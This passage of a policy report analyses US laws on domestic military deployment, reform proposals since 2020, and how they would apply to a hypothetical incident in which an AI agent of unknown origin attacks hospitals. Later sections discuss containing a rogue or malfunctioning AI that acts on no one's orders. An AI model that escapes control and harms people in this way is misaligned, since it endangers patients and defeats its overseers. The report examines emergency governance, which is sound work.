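A company in the example incident would not already have a lawsuit under way, but it might have an easier case than California did in June. If soldiers had locked it out of its servers, it could show a concrete injury, and a written order from the military might be enough evidence for a temporary ruling. A judge could hear an emergency request within hours. The company would still have to know that the military was responsible, and if soldiers had deleted data on the first day without keeping a copy, a ruling on the second day could not restore it.

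### Legal advice before the operation

Legal advice is the most useful limit during a short emergency because a military lawyer can object before anyone enters a network. The Congressional Research Service attributes most of the Posse Comitatus Act's practical effect to the armed forces' own compliance. It says they have long stayed out of civilian affairs when they believed that getting involved would break the Act.

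The Los Angeles deployment shows how much this depends on senior officials. Their instructions allowed four of the twelve functions that the troops' training materials prohibited. The troops generally followed the advice they received, but Breyer found it was wrong.

Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice to commanders, but it does not guarantee that the lawyers will keep their jobs. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can also overrule military lawyers, and it does not always favour restraint, as its broad view of the military purpose doctrine shows.

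Legal advice can keep officials from breaking the law, but it can also protect those who do. If the Office of Legal Counsel approves an operation, such as entering a hospital's network, and a court later finds it illegal, the people who carried it out can argue that they did not act willfully.

Legal advice is probably most dependable when a commander is about to exceed the rules by mistake. It is much less dependable when the president or the Secretary of Defense wants the operation to go ahead and can find a lawyer who agrees. In the example incident, even an independent lawyer would have trouble advising the team while nobody knew who had launched the AI agent. The lawyer could still insist that the team record its reasons for acting, keep copies of anything it deleted and ask for advice again when the evidence changed. A judge could also examine those records later.

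## How have people proposed to change these laws since 2020?

Since 2020, reformers have mostly tried to narrow the Insurrection Act, set a time limit on deployments and give courts clear power to review them. Congress has adopted almost none of this. The reformers were thinking of riots and protests, and the most detailed bill does not mention computers.

### Washington, June 2020

On 1 June 2020, a week after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, President Trump threatened to send the military into cities and states that did not stop the unrest. Around the time he spoke, federal police were pushing protesters away from Lafayette Square, next to the White House, with National Guard troops nearby. Trump then walked across the square to a church with Defense Secretary Mark Esper and General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer. That night, Guard helicopters hovered low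 over protesters elsewhere in Washington. The Army also moved about 1,600 active-duty soldiers to bases near the city.

Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act, and Esper said publicly two days later that he opposed invoking it. The troops on the streets came from the District of Columbia's Guard and from the eleven states whose governors had agreed to send theirs. In the Justice Department's view, the Posse Comitatus Act applied to neither group.

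The events of June 2020 therefore showed that a president could threaten to use the very broad Insurrection Act, and could also put thousands of troops in the capital without invoking it. These were separate problems, so a bill that only tightened the Act would not have affected the deployment.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, published *4 Ways Congress Can Amend the Insurrection Act* on 12 June 2020. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced his first bill on the subject that year, according to his office.

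Congress enacted much less. The defence act for 2021, which it passed over Trump's veto, requires federal officers and troops who respond to a civil disturbance to show who they are and which agency or service they belong to. A year later, Congress extended the Posse Comitatus Act to the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force. Neither change affected the president's power to send troops.

### What the main proposals would change

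The CIVIL Act is one of the simpler proposals. According to Representative Omar's office, it would let presidents invoke the Insurrection Act only to protect civil rights. The bill would add a reference to civil-rights laws to one clause of section 253. That change seems too small to impose such a limit, because section 252 would still cover obstruction of any federal law.

The bill's other change to section 252, which may matter more, would delete the words "the President considers". Those words give the government its best textual argument that courts should defer to the president. Without them, a judge could ask whether the courts were in fact unable to enforce the law, and not just whether the president thought so.

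In 2024 a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and scholars, published principles for reforming the Insurrection Act. Its chairs were Bob Bauer, President Obama's former White House counsel, and Jack Goldsmith, a former Justice Department official under President George W. Bush. The group wanted to drop outdated terms and allow deployments only when violence overwhelms the civilian authorities. The president would consult the state's governor first and report to Congress within 24 hours. Congress would have to approve any deployment longer than 30 days. Sumability's *Bipartisan Group Seeks to Reform 1807 Insurrection Act, Curb Presidential Power* also gives this limit.

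The U.S. Senate's *Insurrection Act of 2025* (2025) goes into much more detail. Blumenthal introduced it on 12 June 2025, five days after Trump called up the California Guard, and it resembles a draft that the Brennan Center had published in 2022. It would replace all five sections of the current Act and make troops a "last resort". The president could use them in these cases:

- an insurrection overwhelms state or local authorities (if it is against the state or local government, the governor must also ask for help);
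- domestic violence overwhelms them, and the governor or a supermajority of the legislature asks for help;
- obstruction of the law deprives people of constitutional rights, and the civilian authorities cannot or will not protect them;
- private actors obstruct federal law in a way that immediately threatens public safety, and civilian police cannot deal with it;
- a state or its agents obstruct federal law, and federal civilian officers are not enough.

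Before sending troops, the president would have to issue a proclamation naming the exact ground for doing so. He would also have to send Congress a report in which the Attorney General certified that other options had failed or would probably fail. The head of each service involved would have to certify that its troops were "trained, equipped, and able" to do the job.

| Proposal | When could the president use troops? | Time limit | Role of the courts |
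|---|---|---|---|
| Current Insurrection Act | Four broad grounds | None | Not mentioned |
| CIVIL Act | To protect civil rights, according to its sponsor | 14 days unless Congress extends it | Expedited lawsuits; no reference to what the president "considers" |
| American Law Institute group | Violence that overwhelms civilian authorities | 30 days unless Congress approves more | The group relied mainly on Congress |
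| Insurrection Act of 2025 | The five cases above | 7 days, then 14 days for each approval by Congress | Expedited lawsuits; "substantial evidence" needed for the president's findings |

Congress can already end a deployment by passing a law, but the president can veto it, so in practice stopping him takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The time limits would instead end a deployment if Congress did nothing. Under the 2025 bill, the deployment would end after a week unless both houses voted to continue it.

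However, the president could start a new seven-day period without a vote by issuing a new proclamation based on "a material and significant change in factual circumstances". The bill does not cap how many times he could do this.

Its provisions on courts are unusually generous to plaintiffs. Anyone who has been injured by a deployment or has "a credible fear of injury" could sue, and appeals would go straight to the Supreme Court. Skipping the appeals court would have mattered in Los Angeles, where the Ninth Circuit twice paused Judge Breyer's orders, although the Supreme Court could have paused them too. Congress cannot waive the constitutional rule that a plaintiff needs a real injury, so people who only suspect military surveillance might still lose, as the plaintiffs did in *Laird v. Tatum*.

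Two law professors want to go further than the 2025 bill. Braver (2026), in *Eliminating the Insurrection Act's Broadest Triggers and Deference*, argues that Congress should end judicial deference, limit the president's protective power and drop the obstruction trigger, which the bill narrows but keeps. Mary McCord, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division who teaches at Georgetown, would replace the existing laws with a single modern statute. Her proposal, *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026), includes enforceable limits and judicial review.

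Braver and McCord both respond to a weakness in the bill, which would rewrite the Insurrection Act but leave section 12406, the protective power and the military purpose doctrine unchanged. A president who could not meet the new conditions would look for another source of authority. Trump used other authority in 2025, when he relied on section 12406 and a claimed "constitutional exception" to send troops to Los Angeles.

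### The Guard gaps

Guard members in Title 32 status serve under a governor but at federal expense. The 2025 bill would bar the government from using them to put down an insurrection, deal with domestic violence or enforce the law. The ban would have stopped the troops from eleven states from doing police work in Washington in 2020, though the government could have argued that guarding a building or a line of federal officers is not enforcing the law.

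The ban applies even when the state's governor wants the help. A governor who needed Guard members for riot control would have to put them on state active duty at the state's expense or ask the president to use the Insurrection Act. Nunn's narrower proposal would apply the Posse Comitatus Act to Title 32 missions that the president requests.

The bill treats the District of Columbia as a state, which would presumably let the mayor make the requests that governors make elsewhere. But the president would still command the District's Guard. If its members served under District law rather than Title 32, the Justice Department could rely on its 1989 opinion and argue that the new ban did not apply to them. Giving the mayor command would close this gap more reliably. The House voted for that in 2021 as part of its defence bill, but the provision was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

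The House also voted in 2022 to exclude evidence the military gathered in violation of the Posse Comitatus Act. The measure would have given defendants like Michael Dreyer the remedy the Ninth Circuit refused. It did not become law either.

### Where the bills stand

The 2025 bill has 20 sponsors, none of them a Republican, according to GovInfo's *Insurrection Act of 2025* (2025). A year after the bill was introduced, congress.wiki showed no progress beyond its referral to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A House bill with the same stated purpose went to committee on 23 June 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 4076*, and does not appear to have advanced since.

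Supporters have also tried to make changes through the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but the Insurrection Act remains unchanged. In July 2025, an amendment with much the same wording as Blumenthal's bill came before the House Armed Services Committee (2025). The House bill that summer instead loosened one limit, according to Defense One (2025), by removing the expiry date on military support for police counterterrorism operations. Later that year, Senate Democrats proposed amendments to limit Guard deployments to American cities, according to Particle.news' *Senate Passes $925 Billion Defense Bill After Amendment Deal*.

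In July 2026 the Illinois Democrats Tammy Duckworth and Dick Durbin filed five amendments to the Senate's defence bill for 2027. As the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Durbin Announce NDAA Amendments* (2026) describes them, four would affect domestic deployments or military help for police:

- One would apply the Posse Comitatus Act to the National Guard.
- Another would bar the Defense Department from spending money on anything that violates the Act.
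- A third would make the president notify Congress, with a written justification, before lending police military equipment or bases. Congress would have to approve any such support lasting more than 30 days.
- The fourth would withhold money for some domestic deployments until the department reported on how deployments affect readiness. It would exempt deployments that local elected officials had agreed to, along with responses to local emergencies.

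The House and Senate committees approved their versions of the defence bill by 44 votes to 12 and 18 to 9 respectively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill in mid-July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). ASA, a trade association, expected no vote on a compromise until after the November elections, according to its update *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. None of the five amendments appears to have become law by early December 2026.

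The midterm elections have improved the prospects for reform. Democratic victories will "dramatically reshape the balance of power" in January, according to CBS News' *Congress returns for lame-duck sprint after bruising midterm losses for GOP* (2026). Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, sees an opportunity for Congress to start limiting the president's emergency powers more generally. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Blumenthal's bill has no Republican sponsor. An amendment to a defence bill is more promising, because the president can't veto it without vetoing the whole bill.

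### The case against tighter limits

None of the bills in the table requires Congress to vote before a deployment. There is a good argument against requiring a vote, since presidents may need to act within hours and Congress is slow. The 2025 bill requires the president to consult Congress only "to the maximum extent practicable". The paperwork could still cause delay, because an Attorney General who did not yet understand an emergency would struggle to certify that civilian agencies could not handle it.

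Opponents have a stronger argument about civil-rights enforcement, because the Insurrection Act's most admired uses were against state governments. President Eisenhower, for example, sent troops to Little Rock over the governor's objections. The 2025 bill would still allow that without a governor's request, and it expressly covers obstruction of the Voting Rights Act, but its time limit would make a long deployment harder to sustain. The 101st Airborne stayed in Little Rock until late November 1957, and the federalized Guard stayed until the school year ended in May. The bill allows one week initially and 14 days for each approval by Congress, so Congress would have had to approve the deployment about five times to keep the paratroopers there and about 17 times to keep the Guard.

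Southern senators would have fought each of those votes. The bill's procedures would have prevented them from filibustering the resolution or holding it in committee, but a simple majority in either house could have ended the protection of nine schoolchildren by not supporting the resolution. Eisenhower might have used new proclamations to get around the limit, at least while events kept changing. The American Law Institute group's 30-day limit would suit a case like this better. Congress could also keep the seven-day limit for riots and allow longer deployments to enforce a court order.

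The voting-rights provision could help people whom local officials are keeping from the polls, but congress.wiki warns that voters might find the troops intimidating. The bill addresses this risk partly by keeping the existing criminal laws against stationing troops at polling places.

Opponents also fear that judges will second-guess emergencies, a concern that Justice Alito raised in *Trump v. Illinois*. The 2025 bill's "substantial evidence" standard partly addresses this concern, because it ordinarily requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion, even if the judge would have decided differently. A president with a credible intelligence report could meet that standard fairly easily. Braver's proposal to end deference is more vulnerable to Alito's objection, but it would do more to restrain a president who exaggerates an emergency.

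Some opponents want to keep the president's options open. In 2026 Representative Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, objected to proposed limits on using military lawyers in civilian prosecutions, calling them "a direct attack on the administration", according to Puresource News. Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, replied that the proposal basically restored the limits of posse comitatus.

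### Would the proposals work for an AI emergency?

The 2025 bill does not define digital harm, mention cyber operations or provide for an incident whose cause is unknown. The summaries of the CIVIL Act and the Duckworth and Durbin amendments do not mention these subjects either, apart from a reference to surveillance equipment. Courts would have to decide how language about violence and obstruction applies to software, as they would under the current Act.

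The bill's wording would in some ways fit an AI incident better than current law does. It covers private actors who obstruct federal law with enough "force or capacity" to overwhelm the police. A lone criminal with a powerful AI agent might have enough capacity to qualify, but one person cannot form the "combination" or "conspiracy" that section 253 now refers to. The obstruction would also have to threaten public safety immediately, as disabling hospitals would.

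A foreign attack would be harder to fit under the bill, because a foreign army's hackers are neither "private actors" nor a state or its agents, as the bill defines "State" to mean an American one. A president responding to such an attack would probably have to rely on the military purpose doctrine. That may be the right result, since repelling an attack is defence. But section 252 of the current Act covers obstructions without specifying who causes them, so the bill would remove a possible legal basis for using troops when officials suspected a foreign state but could not prove it.

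Neither the current law nor the bill fits an AI malfunction very well. If an AI agent acts on no one's orders, there may be no private actor behind the obstruction, and there would be no one to receive the required order for "the lawbreakers to disperse peaceably."

The bill would also limit what a military cyber team could do after a valid proclamation. Section 253 now lets the president use troops "or any other means", and government lawyers could cite that phrase to justify hacking. The bill drops the phrase and says that nothing in the new chapter authorizes actions that violate federal law. A team that entered the networks of the six companies that refused help in the example incident would therefore face serious legal risk under the main hacking statute, even after the president's proclamation.

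The other proposals could affect ordinary military help. The Duckworth and Durbin amendment on equipment would require notice to Congress before the military lent the FBI isolated servers for studying a captured copy of the AI agent. Lending equipment is one of the safest kinds of military help because civilians remain in charge, so officials should try it first, and the amendment would add a step before they could. The delay might be short, but allowing notice afterwards in urgent cyber incidents would avoid it.

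Section 282, the existing statute on weapons of mass destruction, is a better model. It lets troops deal with the weapon but generally leaves searches and arrests to civilians. A similar law for software could let military engineers contain an attack on hospitals before anyone knew the cause, while leaving the criminal investigation to the FBI. Such a law would fit naturally into McCord's single statute.

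### The military's place in AI emergency plans

Plans for AI emergencies have focused on how to detect and contain a dangerous system, and much less on who has the legal power to do it. In a 2025 exercise by RAND, a research organization that often works for the Pentagon, participants played senior American officials facing deadly cyberattacks by AI agents. They did not know at first who or what was responsible. The scenario is close to the example incident, and the participants faced the same problem that the military purpose doctrine creates, because the right response to a foreign state differs from the right response to a runaway program.

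Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined three more extreme measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025): shutting down the global internet, releasing other AI systems to hunt the rogue one, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics. Only the armed forces could carry out the last. He found serious problems with all three, including enormous collateral damage. None of the reform proposals would clearly authorize a president to use any of them in the United States.

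Gruetzemacher's plan for runaway systems calls for national-security-level authorization, but that would not by itself permit soldiers to act. For example, the president might have to approve cutting off a data centre, but its operator could carry out the order. Barnett and colleagues likewise focus on the technical steps in a shutdown, most of which cloud companies could take.

Government policy also tends to favour civilian agencies. President Obama's 2016 directive on major cyber incidents put the FBI in charge of investigating the attackers and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of helping the victims. The White House's August 2026 programme against foreign cybercriminals keeps that preference, at least in its public text.

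### A seven-day limit and a 72-hour emergency

Suppose the 2025 bill had become law before the example incident. Twelve hours after the AI agent reaches the hospitals, the president issues a proclamation blaming private hackers, based on early FBI evidence. Cyber Command starts work under the new authority.

The seven-day limit would expire at hour 180, more than four days after officials learned the cause. The CIVIL Act's 14-day limit would expire at hour 348, and the American Law Institute group's 30-day limit at about hour 732. So none of these limits would end the operation during the 72 hours when nobody knows what is happening. The rules that matter in that period are the triggers, the certifications and any provision for a quick lawsuit.

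The bill is best read as letting a court stop the troops during the first week, because one section lets injured people seek an injunction without making them wait. But another section says that no authority may be exercised "after the 7-day period" if a court has blocked it, and a government lawyer might argue that this implies a court cannot stop the troops sooner. Congress could easily clarify the wording.

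Congress would have to move quickly to let the operation continue past hour 180. A member could introduce a resolution as soon as the president signed the proclamation. The committees could hold it for three calendar days, until about hour 84. The Senate could then debate it for up to 14 hours. The House could not take it up under the special procedure until the third legislative day after its committees finished, at about hour 156 if it met every day. That would leave about a day for the House to vote and the president to sign. If the member waited a day to introduce the resolution, the authority might expire before the resolution became law. Congressional leaders could speed this up, and would probably try to if patients were still in danger.

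If investigators confirmed at hour 72 that American criminals had launched the agent, the operation could continue until hour 180, and Congress could extend it. If they instead found a malfunction, the operation would immediately lose its legal basis, because the president may use the authority "only if" one of the listed conditions exists. Cyber Command should then stop any work that depended on the proclamation, without waiting for the seven days to end. It could keep repairing the networks of the 30 companies that had invited it in, because that work did not depend on the Insurrection Act.

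The exception for changed facts would be easy to abuse in an AI incident. If an AI agent kept moving, the president could report something new every day, such as its move to another hospital or state, or a rewritten version of the program. Any of these might count as a "material and significant change" and start another seven days. A judge could reject a trivial change, but only if someone sued.

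The deadline would be most useful in the weeks after the emergency. Military teams might want to leave monitoring software on company networks in case a copy of the agent had survived. Nobody could be sure when the last copy was gone, so under the current Act the monitoring could continue indefinitely. The bill would require any monitoring that relied on the proclamation to end when the proclamation did, even if no soldier was operating the software. To continue it, the government would have to persuade the companies to keep the software, transfer the monitoring to a civilian agency, or ask Congress for another 14 days.
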